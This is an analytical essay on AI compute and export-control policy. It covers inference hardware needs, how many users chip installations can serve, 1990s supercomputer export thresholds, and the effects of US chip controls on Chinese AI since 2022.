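### Memory and operations

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, so a large model needs a lot of fast memory even for a single user. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model whose trillion weights take up 500 GB when stored at four bits each.

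The chips also perform about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight that the model uses to produce a token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion weights but uses 49 billion per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 10^14 operations. Training GPT-4 took about 200 billion times as many.

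The table shows the memory that four open-weight models of 2026 need at four bits per weight. The model sizes come from *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) and the test pages of their firm, SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip industry. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, and a standard server holds eight of them.

| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights | Smallest practical hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
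| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Three H100 servers |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | Two H100 servers |
| GLM-5.3 | 744 billion | 372 GB | One H100 server |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | One gaming chip |

These are minimum figures because the chips also need memory for the KV cache, which holds intermediate results from the conversation so far. For Kimi K2.6, the cache takes about 280 MB per user at 8,000 tokens of text and 4.5 GB at 128,000. Kimi K3 does not fit on one server of eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. Quilici and colleagues found that chips of the H100's generation struggled to run it on long tasks.

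Serving many people together takes much less chip time per person, because the chips can read the weights once and use them for everyone. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, a rack of 72 GB200 chips takes about 0.87 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for one user of Kimi K2.6, and about 1.27 seconds to write 1,000 tokens each for 800 users. A person who runs a private copy therefore uses the hardware very inefficiently, but that hardly matters if they need only one copy.

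### How soon consumer chips catch up

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that consumer chips catch up within a year is for a single gaming chip, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 and has 32 GB of memory. The estimated lag was 6 to 12 months. One of the models behind the estimate, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, came out in July 2025 and scored 53 on an index of several tests, one point more than OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. It scored slightly lower on difficult science questions, with 71% against o1's 75%.

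The practical lag is probably longer, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because developers often tune small models to particular tests. Epoch AI does not appear to have updated the estimate since, and the tests it used are mostly short questions. Long tasks need much more memory, and gaming chips have little of it. The estimate is therefore better evidence about answering questions than about the long, independent work that distinguishes the best models of 2026.

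### What 760 H100s can serve

A useful example of a medium-sized installation is one with about 760 H100s, the quantity on which the threshold in the US rule of November 2026 is based. These chips fill 95 servers. The number of people they can serve can be calculated from published speed tests, but it varies enormously with the type of service.

One of the most favourable tests is LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), in which the developers of the serving software SGLang ran DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100s. They used separate servers for reading prompts and writing answers. With prompts of 2,000 tokens, a server could read 52,300 tokens a second or write 22,300. Suppose each user sends 2,000 tokens and receives 1,000. The best division of the 95 servers is then 44 for reading and 51 for writing, and together they write

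51 × 22,300 = 1.14 million tokens a second.

About 57,000 people could receive answers at the same time, each at 20 tokens a second, which is several times faster than most people read.

DeepSeek's own service did about two thirds as well per server. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's figures for one day in February 2025, when the service generated 168 billion tokens using an average of 227 servers. The servers contained H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Each server generated about 8,600 tokens a second, so 95 of them could serve about 39,000 people at once.

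Another test gives a far lower number. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, users sent 8,000-token prompts, and each user received a 1,000-token answer at 30 tokens a second. Each chip processed 116 tokens a second, counting both prompts and answers.

| Source of the speed | Prompt and answer, in tokens | Tokens a second per user | Simultaneous users on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 2,000 and 1,000 | 20 (assumed) | 57,000 |
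| DeepSeek's own service | Varied | 20–22 | 39,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 8,000 and 1,000 | 30 | 330 |

The lowest figure depends partly on how fast the replies are. With slower replies, the same type of chip reached 1,376 tokens a second, twelve times as many. Memory also matters a great deal. The H200 performs calculations at the same speed as the H100 but has more memory, and in SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* it processed 982 tokens a second with replies at 50 tokens a second per user, compared with 74 for the H100. The serving software also differed, so memory explains only part of the gap.

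An installation of this size can serve many more people over a day than at any one moment, and it can serve millions if they use it only for short conversations. At DeepSeek's production speed, 95 servers (760 H100s) generate about 70 billion tokens a day. If the average user requested ten 500-token answers a day, that would be enough for 14 million people, or somewhat fewer in practice because requests cluster at busy times.

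Agents need much more computing power because they work through a task in many steps, and at each step the chips have to take account of a growing record of the earlier ones. Quilici and colleagues replayed real programming sessions and found that the median request to DeepSeek V4 Pro contained 88,000 tokens of input. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips could handle 384 such sessions at once, mainly because most of each input was already in memory. In a test with a different model, SemiAnalysis found that the closely related GB300 processed about 13 times as many tokens a second as an H100. If that ratio applied here, 760 H100s could run roughly 3,000 sessions. This estimate combines results from two models and two slightly different chips, so it gives only the order of magnitude.

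### A few copies and a mass service

A group that wants to run a few copies needs only a small part of such an installation. In LMSYS's comparison, a simpler setup of two servers generated about 8,600 tokens a second in total, enough for about 430 short conversations at once. Those servers hold sixteen H100s, about 2% of the 760 in the larger installation. Renting them costs about $680 a day at the retail price SemiAnalysis lists, $1.78 per chip per hour.

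Broad limits on compute cannot realistically stop a group from running a model that has already spread. A limit low enough to stop the group from renting sixteen chips would also stop most universities and small companies, and the group could still use chips it already owned. Governments could ask cloud companies for their billing records, but Ansari notes that these do not cover chips on a user's own premises. If a few runs are enough to cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone plan a single attack, a late restriction on compute offers almost no protection.

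Large numbers of agents are easier to limit. Epoch AI estimates from reports about Meta that the company's employees each used around a million output tokens a day. A million people using tokens at that rate would need 11.6 million tokens a second, which would take about 10,800 H100s at DeepSeek's production speed. Agents typically have longer inputs, which might cut output per chip to a third and raise the requirement to over 30,000 H100s. No one can assemble that many chips from gaming computers or a few small rentals, and a government that restricts sales can reduce how many people get the service.

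The same distinction applies to armed forces. A small model on a drone runs on the drone's built-in chip, whereas analysing a country's intercepted communications takes a large data centre. A limit on new chips can restrict the analysis but does not affect drones already in service.

For large services, the effect can again be expressed as a delay. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for inference grows 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. A country that grew at the same rate but permanently lost half of its capacity would reach any given level of service

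ln(2) / ln(3.4) = 0.57 years,

or about 7 months, later.

### Who has run short of compute

Demand has already exceeded the capacity of some Chinese services. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released its GLM-4.7 model in December 2025, and demand overwhelmed its servers. According to an article by Asia Society, an American organisation, Zhipu then limited new sign-ups for its programming product to 20% of their earlier daily number. The article also cites repeated periods of poor service at DeepSeek. It concludes that building a model is very different from running it for users worldwide, and that the United States should tighten its controls.

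Both examples are good evidence of a shortage, but weaker evidence that export controls caused it. American companies had similar trouble without any such controls. The software developer Alderson noted in early 2026 that Anthropic's claude.ai had been fully available only 98.92% of the time over 30 days, or about eight hours of disruption.

A worldwide shortage is a plausible explanation for some of these problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by then could generate 20 billion tokens a second if every request were short, but only 500 million if each request came with 128,000 tokens of input. It estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year. These figures are very uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large their models are. But whatever caused the shortage, a service that is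 turning customers away would use additional chips immediately, so a restriction that withholds them reduces the number of people the service can serve.

Companies can also get more from the chips they have. In May 2025, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company could meet growing demand for inference with better software, smaller models and Chinese-made chips. The search company Baidu described a similar approach, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Chinese tech giants reveal how they're dealing with U.S. chip curbs*. Controls have not stopped large services from growing. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose by 53% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The figure does not show how much faster revenue would have grown with unrestricted access to chips.

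When the United States extended its controls to rented computing power in November 2026, companies that build products on existing models were much less worried than the developers of those models. Jia Zijian, founder of the education technology company Inspired AI, said the effect on such companies had been minimal because very few of them train their own models. He added in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that even those that train specialised models do not need very powerful chips. But Lau said the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay Tencent's next models. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also expected the rule to affect mainly large pre-training runs.

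Jia's account is consistent with the difference in compute between training a model and using one, but he was speaking only days after the announcement, and for one part of the industry. Companies that buy access to someone else's model would notice a shortage later, when the provider raised its prices or limited their use. His statement is reasonable evidence that the controls caused no immediate disruption, but we can infer little from it about their effect after a year or two.

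### When more inference makes a model more capable

Compute limits how many people can use a model, but the same model can also solve harder problems if it gets more compute for each one. It can write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, or work as an agent that tests its own results and tries again. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a 2026 conference talk, gives 20 to 100 steps as a typical range for agent tasks. A group with very few chips may therefore have the same weights as a large company and still be unable to get the same results.

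Repeated attempts show the effect most clearly. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of finding a flaw in a piece of software on each independent attempt, and can check whether it has succeeded. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.95^n.

The chance of at least one success is 99.4% with 100 attempts and only 40% with 10. Taking away 90% of an attacker's compute would therefore make success within a given period much less likely. However, an attacker who can wait ten times as long can still make all 100 attempts. The restriction delays the result, and how much it protects depends on whether someone repairs the flaw in the meantime. Real attempts are also less independent than this calculation assumes, since a model that has misunderstood a problem will often make the same mistake again.

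OpenAI's researchers seem to find additional inference worth paying for. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, their spending on programming agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month. Spending measures use rather than results, so this does not prove that each doubling made the researchers more productive. But if research increasingly depends on large numbers of agents, a shortage of inference chips will also slow the development of new models, which strengthens the case for restricting compute after a model has spread.

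Falling inference costs weaken a restriction over time. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If a restriction removed 90% of a country's chips and inference costs there then fell 9-fold a year, the remaining chips could do the original amount of work after about 13 months, or after about 4 months if costs fell 900-fold a year.

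Costs would probably fall less than this in a restricted country. Part of the fall comes from better chips, which the country may be unable to buy. That can matter a lot for agents, where the GB300 has a thirteenfold advantage over the H100. Some of the rest comes from smaller models with the same test scores, and developers publish many of those for anyone to download. Better serving software spreads just as easily. LMSYS published all the code for its test, in which software improvements made the same chips write answers five times as fast.

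Whether the falling cost of inference eventually cancels the restriction depends on the task. Translating a document or answering a routine question takes a limited amount of compute, and once that amount is cheap, a shortage of chips hardly matters. When attackers and defenders of computer systems compete, cheaper inference helps both sides, so an attacker with a tenth of the defenders' chips can still make only a tenth as many attempts. A late restriction can preserve that disadvantage for as long as it keeps the ratio of chips the same, even as the attacker's absolute capability grows.

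## Supercomputer export controls in the 1990s

The United States has restricted computing power before, while ordinary machines were catching up with the restricted ones. From 1949 it coordinated its export limits with its allies, and until the mid-1980s its own rules covered nearly every computer sold to a communist country. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) found few cases during the Cold War in which those countries secretly obtained and used a fast Western computer. Personal computers made such broad control impossible because factories in many countries were making millions of them. In January 1985 the Commerce Department freed the first models for export, and the controls came to focus on supercomputers, the fastest machines of their day, which governments used to design nuclear weapons, break codes and track submarines.

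### A threshold that kept rising

American companies dominated the supercomputer market, and Japan was their main competitor. In 1984 the two governments agreed to control exports jointly, at first through a list of about ten models. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), a measure of peak speed calculated from a computer's hardware. Faster machines needed security arrangements, which could include round-the-clock surveillance and audits of how the computer had been used.

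The United States then raised the threshold repeatedly. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) lists the changes. For 1996 onward, the table gives the limit for civilian buyers in a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia and India.

| Date set or announced | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
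| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, doubling about every 13 months, mostly because ordinary computers became faster. By 1998 a personal computer with Intel's Pentium II chip could reach 408 MTOPS, more than twice the supercomputer threshold of 1991, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. The government reportedly raised the limit in 2002 in response to Intel's Itanium chip. A popular server with 32 of these chips came to 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit, so the government had apparently chosen the limit to allow exports of a product that companies wanted to sell.

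The 1996 rules were also meant to target particular users. Sales to military buyers in China, Russia and the other countries in that group needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS, and sales to civilian buyers only above 7,000. Exporters had to determine whether a buyer was military or civilian, but industry and government officials told GAO that companies lacked the information to do so, particularly in China. Unlicensed computers went to China and Russia, including 17 that reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $8.5 million.

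Congress responded by requiring exporters to give ten days' notice of sales above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries. It also required government officials to visit the machines after delivery. A visit can confirm where a computer is, but not what its owner runs on it. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a computer's real use was easy to hide.

### Three conditions and two bounds

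*Building on the Basics*, which the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned from Stanford University, offered a method for choosing the threshold. Goodman and his co-authors argued that a control on fast computers makes sense only under three conditions:

1. Some important military or intelligence applications need high-performance computers, and slower ones cannot do the work or do it much worse.
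2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to pursue those applications.
3. The computers have features that make effective control possible.

If either of the first two conditions fails, the control has no purpose. If the third fails, it cannot work.

These conditions set two bounds on the threshold. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computers that countries of concern can get anyway, because the machines are too common to control or because those countries can build them. The upper bound is the lowest speed above the lower bound that any application requires. To find it, the researchers looked for the slowest computer that could usefully run each application. A threshold between the two bounds affects only machines that governments can control and covers every application that the control can protect. If all the important applications can run on computers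 below the lower bound, no such threshold exists.

The gap between the bounds narrows over time if no new applications appear. Better algorithms slowly reduce the computing power that a given application needs, while the speed of uncontrollable machines rises quickly. Once those machines are fast enough for the application, export controls can no longer withhold the computing power it needs.

Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Clusters of research and development applications began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and clusters of military operations began at about 10,000. They compared four ranges for the threshold.

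| Threshold in MTOPS | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 4,200–5,000 | Covers everything controllable, but becomes obsolete in 1996 and 1997 |
| 5,000–7,000 | Gives up very few further applications and, near 7,000, lasts through 1996 |
| 7,000–10,000 | Gives up the design of acoustic sensors, some radar processing and infrared detection of threats to ships |
| 10,000–15,000 | Also gives up military weather forecasting, unmanned aircraft and some simulations of nuclear blasts |

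The government's 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers fits this analysis well. GAO summarised the finding behind it as a warning that control below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much and become increasingly ineffectual, although the study itself forecast this for about 1997. GAO found no such basis for the military limit of 2,000 MTOPS, and officials could not explain why they had set it at less than half the speed that the study described as uncontrollable.

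The forecasts also give a rough idea of how long a control could delay access. If the lower bound rose steadily from 7,500 MTOPS at the start of 1997 to 16,000 at the end of 1999, it would pass 10,000 in early 1998. A control in mid-1995 could therefore be expected to delay access to a computer for the 10,000-MTOPS applications by a little over two and a half years, and to one for the 7,000-MTOPS applications by about a year and a half.

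Export controls could no longer restrict the computers needed for most applications. The designers of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, had used a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS. The basic design of a working nuclear weapon also required no computer that export controls could restrict. The evidence for these judgements is weaker than the precise figures might lead readers to think. The researchers reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications in three months, but could interview the users of only a few. Most users had never considered how slow a computer they could manage with.

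In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer extended the method and concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker. They found many important applications, but few that clearly met all three conditions. The government based much of its 1999 revision of the controls on this second study.

### What makes a computer controllable

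Machines are more or less controllable depending on how much a government and its companies are willing to spend on tracking them. Goodman and colleagues identified several features that affect the cost.

Export controls are easier to enforce on a large computer, which is hard to move and may need liquid cooling and a special power supply, than on a desktop machine, which can go anywhere. The number sold matters even more. A manufacturer can easily track a dozen computers, but companies' estimates of how many would be difficult to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. Cheaper models sell in greater numbers, especially below about half a million dollars, the most that many university and company departments could spend on their own authority. Manufacturers also sold these models through dealers, so no single company followed each machine from the factory to its user.

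Export controls are easier to enforce when buyers depend on the vendor, because the engineers who install and service a supercomputer can see where it is and how its owner uses it. Easy upgrades remove much of that advantage. In 1994 Silicon Graphics, an American computer maker, sold a two-processor machine for $128,000 that its owner could expand to 18 processors. Bought complete, the 18-processor version cost $1.2 million. A buyer could import the small version legally and add processor boards later without telling anyone. When GAO asked, government agencies had no evidence that countries of concern had illegally upgraded exported machines in this way.

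Computers also become harder to control as they age, because owners resell them when they buy replacements and the manufacturer loses track of them. Goodman and colleagues therefore treated a widely sold model as uncontrollable two years after its first shipment, though they thought one year might be more accurate for some models.

### Clusters of ordinary machines

A buyer who could not get a fast computer could link many slower ones instead. A cluster of workstations needed only standard network equipment and software that was free on the internet, so export officials had nothing to control.

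In 1995 clusters were still a poor substitute for supercomputers for many purposes, because their networks carried data 10 to 100 times less effectively than a supercomputer's internal connections. They did well on work that divides into independent pieces, such as analysing many images, but badly on weather prediction, where the processors constantly exchange results. In the examples Timothy Mattson of Intel collected, adding machines typically sped up a cluster until it had 8 to 12, and few clusters gained much beyond that. Goodman and colleagues therefore left clusters out when they set the lower bound.

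That exclusion became harder to defend as networks improved. A congressional committee reported in 1999 that Chinese users were linking less powerful computers to gain speed. In December 2000, GAO concluded in a later report, also titled *Export Controls*, that the system was ineffective because it controlled individual machines and could not prevent countries from clustering slower ones.

Clusters also exposed a weakness in MTOPS, which largely ignored how fast a computer retrieves data from memory and how well its processors communicate. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, adopted a new measure of speed. McLoughlin and Fergusson report the objection that another measure of speed would not solve the underlying problem, which was how fast the technology was improving and spreading around the world.

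### The dispute with GAO

In a 1998 report, GAO criticised the 1995 study by Goodman and colleagues on which the government had relied. GAO said they had asserted, without taking measurements, that computers below certain speeds were uncontrollable. It also said that they had not calculated what tracking the machines would cost, and that their range of 200 to several thousand machines was too vague to serve as a test. GAO further objected that they had discussed only American military uses of fast computers, although the government had asked them to assess how countries of concern could use them.

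Seymour Goodman, the study's principal author, responded to the second criticism by saying that the government did not systematically collect the necessary data, which the study had recommended collecting. The study included a general table of selected countries' abilities but left the full assessment to policymakers and intelligence agencies. The Defense Department said the study was only one of many sources it had used. The Commerce Department defended the decision itself, arguing that computers were widely available and that access to them alone would not improve a country's weapons industry. When GAO asked for the research behind this argument, Commerce cited only the Stanford study.

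GAO was right that the study had not measured the cost of control, but GAO's own export figures give the study some support. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies exported 3,638 computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, and only 329 faster ones. Manufacturers had given a range of sales at which tracking became difficult; 3,638 falls within that range, and 329 is near the bottom of it. The evidence is imperfect because the government relaxed the rules in January 1996, which may have led to some of these sales. It still suggests that 7,000 MTOPS was a sensible limit, at least for a year or two.

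### Foreign availability

The dispute also concerned the foreign availability test in the Export Administration Act of 1979. A product meets the test if buyers in the controlled countries can get a comparable one from outside the United States without restriction, and in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. The law did not require the president to apply the test before relaxing a control.

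GAO applied the test and found that computers above 2,000 MTOPS did not meet it. Three Japanese companies competed with American ones worldwide, but two of them reported no sales to the group of countries that included China and Russia. One German company had made a few sales there, and a British one had never sold outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain all had their own export controls. China and India had used American technology to build a few computers of roughly 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS, and Russia had probably built none above 2,000.

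The Commerce Department called foreign availability a Cold War concept and preferred to ask whether a computer was available worldwide, from any source. The difference matters because American computers can reach buyers through other countries. Officials in Germany and Britain told GAO that they did not enforce American rules on re-exporting computers that had left the United States without a licence. A Chinese buyer might therefore find an American computer in Europe even if no European company made one. GAO's finding shows that foreign manufacturers could not have replaced American supply, but not that the United States could control its own computers once it had sold thousands of them.

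### Applying the test to AI chips

AI chips are easier to control than the computers of the 1990s were, mainly because so few companies can make them. India built its first supercomputer in the early 1990s, partly out of frustration with export controls, using processors that anyone could buy. A country cut off from today's best AI chips cannot easily do the same. Chinese companies' production capacity is still far too small to meet the 1979 definition of foreign availability, even if their chips were just as good.

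Large installations are also easier to find. A single H100 server is small enough to smuggle, but training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place, with enough power and cooling to run them. Renting out chips gives further control, because the data centre keeps them and can cut off a customer. The American rule of November 2026 depends on this. There was a precedent in 1986, when India's weather bureau received a Cray supercomputer under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it.

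By the other criteria, AI chips are less controllable. Manufacturers in the 1990s lost track of their machines once there were several thousand of them, and one large data centre can hold more AI chips than that. The H100 went on sale in 2022, so under the two-year rule it has been uncontrollable since about 2024. Owners can run released models with free software and need little help from the manufacturer. Clustering, once a second-best way around the limit, is now the normal way to build an AI system. If the speed of each chip is limited, a buyer can still link more of them, though the cluster will be larger and more expensive. Such a limit also leaves out memory, as MTOPS largely did, although memory is the H200's main advantage over the H100.

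Whether a workable threshold exists depends on what a government wants to prevent. The hardware needed to run a few copies of a released model is already below any realistic lower bound, but training the most advanced models or serving millions of people still takes hardware far above it.

For a developer trying to reproduce a known capability, the gap exists at first but closes from both sides. Suppose the capability takes 10,000 H100s to develop, and a restricted developer can quietly obtain 100. If efficiency triples each year, and the money that bought those 100 chips buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, the hundredfold gap shrinks 3.9-fold annually and closes after

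ln(100) / ln(3.9) = 3.4 years.

If efficiency grows 10-fold a year, the gap closes after 1.8 years. In the 1990s the government could keep its controls workable by raising the threshold, because the most demanding applications needed much faster machines and their requirements fell slowly. To withhold a fixed AI capability, a government has to lower the threshold every year, while cheaper chips make even the old threshold harder to enforce.

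## What chip export controls have done to Chinese AI since 2022

The United States tightened its controls on AI chips for China from 2022 to 2025 and then loosened them in 2026. Chinese companies added compute and released capable models throughout this period. Both supporters and critics of the controls cite this record as proof that they are right.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its A100 and H100 but had slower connections, so the rule did not cover them. In October 2023 the Commerce Department set much stricter limits on arithmetic speed, which ended sales of both. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its H200 but very fast memory. It sold the H20 in China until April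 2025, when the department began to require a licence. The department lifted the restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended limits on chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration decided in May 2025 not to enforce it. In early 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licence applications for H200 sales to China case by case, and the government put a 25% tariff on the chips. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), exporters must certify that their sales will not materially delay American orders and that total shipments to China will stay below 50% of equivalent shipments to American customers. They must also identify the final users and prevent unauthorised remote access. The Institute for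 Progress, an American think tank, notes that the licensing rule gives no method for determining whether a sale to China takes chips from American customers.

The new policy allows much faster individual chips to be sold to China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* estimates that Nvidia's best controlled chip was 23.6 times as fast as its best uncontrolled one before the change, and 3.54 times as fast under the new policy. Chips that may now be sold have not necessarily reached China, and ChinaTalk left the H200 out of its count of Chinese compute because the orders were still unconfirmed.

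### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk counted chips from every source it could identify. It converted them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100.

| Source of compute | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
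| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figures for legal purchases are the most reliable because the sellers are public companies that report revenue. The figures for smuggled and rented chips come from simulations that draw thousands of combinations of uncertain inputs. A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute Chinese developers would need for the models they train and serve, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two analysts did not share their numbers beforehand, but the second admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

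Published figures for China's share of world compute range from about 5% to 14%, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. It counted only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, excluding smuggled and rented ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a share of about 10% since 2022, based on customs records and domestic production, compared with 72% for the United States. ChinaTalk estimates 14% of an assumed world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. Its figure falls to 9% without rented chips and to about 6% with only legal imports and Huawei's chips, so the three estimates largely agree.

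Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as the 1.8 million ChinaTalk counts inside China. The American stock is about seven times the Chinese one. If the American stock has grown by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 a year, it was the size of today's Chinese stock about 20 to 26 months ago.

### Chips bought before each rule

Chinese companies could legally buy a different group of chips during each interval between the rules.

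| Chips | When Chinese buyers could get them | Number bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 and H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 237,000 | 155,000 |
| H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD's MI308X | Same period as the H20 | 32,500 | 21,500 |

About 86% of the compute that China imported legally arrived after the first controls took effect. Some of the most important purchases came in the one year when Nvidia could sell the H800 to China. DeepSeek used H800s for V3 and R1, the models that made it famous.

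Nobody has separated the chips that companies bought as a reserve from those they would have bought anyway, so these figures are an upper limit on stockpiling. The reserves from before October 2022 no longer matter much, since the A100s in the table make up only about 2% of ChinaTalk's total. The chips that companies bought later were faster and far more numerous. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for inference, so converting H20s to H100-equivalents by rated speed understates China's inference capacity.

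### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all compute in the country. By the delay formula, smuggling has put China about 5 months ahead of where it would otherwise be in physical compute, or 2 to 3 months ahead in effective compute if efficiency triples each year.

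The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this number to account for doubtful allegations, then raised it to 530,000 by assuming that investigators had detected about a quarter of the trade. That detection rate is little more than a guess, and Epoch AI's range for it runs from 10% to 80%. Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged compute, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each was likely to sell, which gives 700,000.

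Other estimates are lower but compatible. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024, which would be 10% of the training compute China acquired that year (range 1 to 40%). ChinaTalk built its figure on the CNAS one, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method to count sellers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Trade records provide separate evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

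Smuggled chips may also be less useful than legal ones because Nvidia does not service them. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers can keep large clusters of them running.

### Domestic chips and the argument about self-reliance

Chinese-made chips provide about half of the compute that ChinaTalk counts inside China, and Huawei's chips provide more than three quarters of that half. During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. Critics of the controls often cite such figures as evidence that the policy backfired, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei revenue and programmers a reason to improve the software for its chips.

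Asia Society's article in defence of the controls answers that the Chinese government has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014 and has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. The controls therefore did not create the policy, although they may have increased its budget or urgency. The events of 2025 also support this answer. Huawei gained its lead partly because Nvidia's official sales had stopped, but those sales did not recover when the American government allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 again, because the Chinese government was by then restricting the chip.

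A larger weakness of the backfire argument is that Chinese chipmakers have more potential customers than chips. The Institute for Progress argues that Huawei cannot meet even domestic demand because export controls on chipmaking tools limit its production. According to Asia Society, the most advanced process of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, costs an estimated 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent, and its yield of working chips is reportedly about a third of TSMC's. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce. With supply this limited, extra demand from companies that cannot buy Nvidia chips adds little output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

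Developers have also been slow to train their models on Chinese chips. Epoch AI found that developers had trained more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 on foreign hardware. That period ended before the H20 restriction, so the proportion may have fallen since. Restricting chips does encourage self-reliance, but restricting chipmaking tools has so far kept the gains small. The effect on Huawei's software and its engineers' experience could last longer, though production figures don't measure it.

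### The gap between Chinese and American models

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months, and every model that led the index was American.

Other comparisons put Chinese models anywhere from level with American ones to eight months behind. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about two months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

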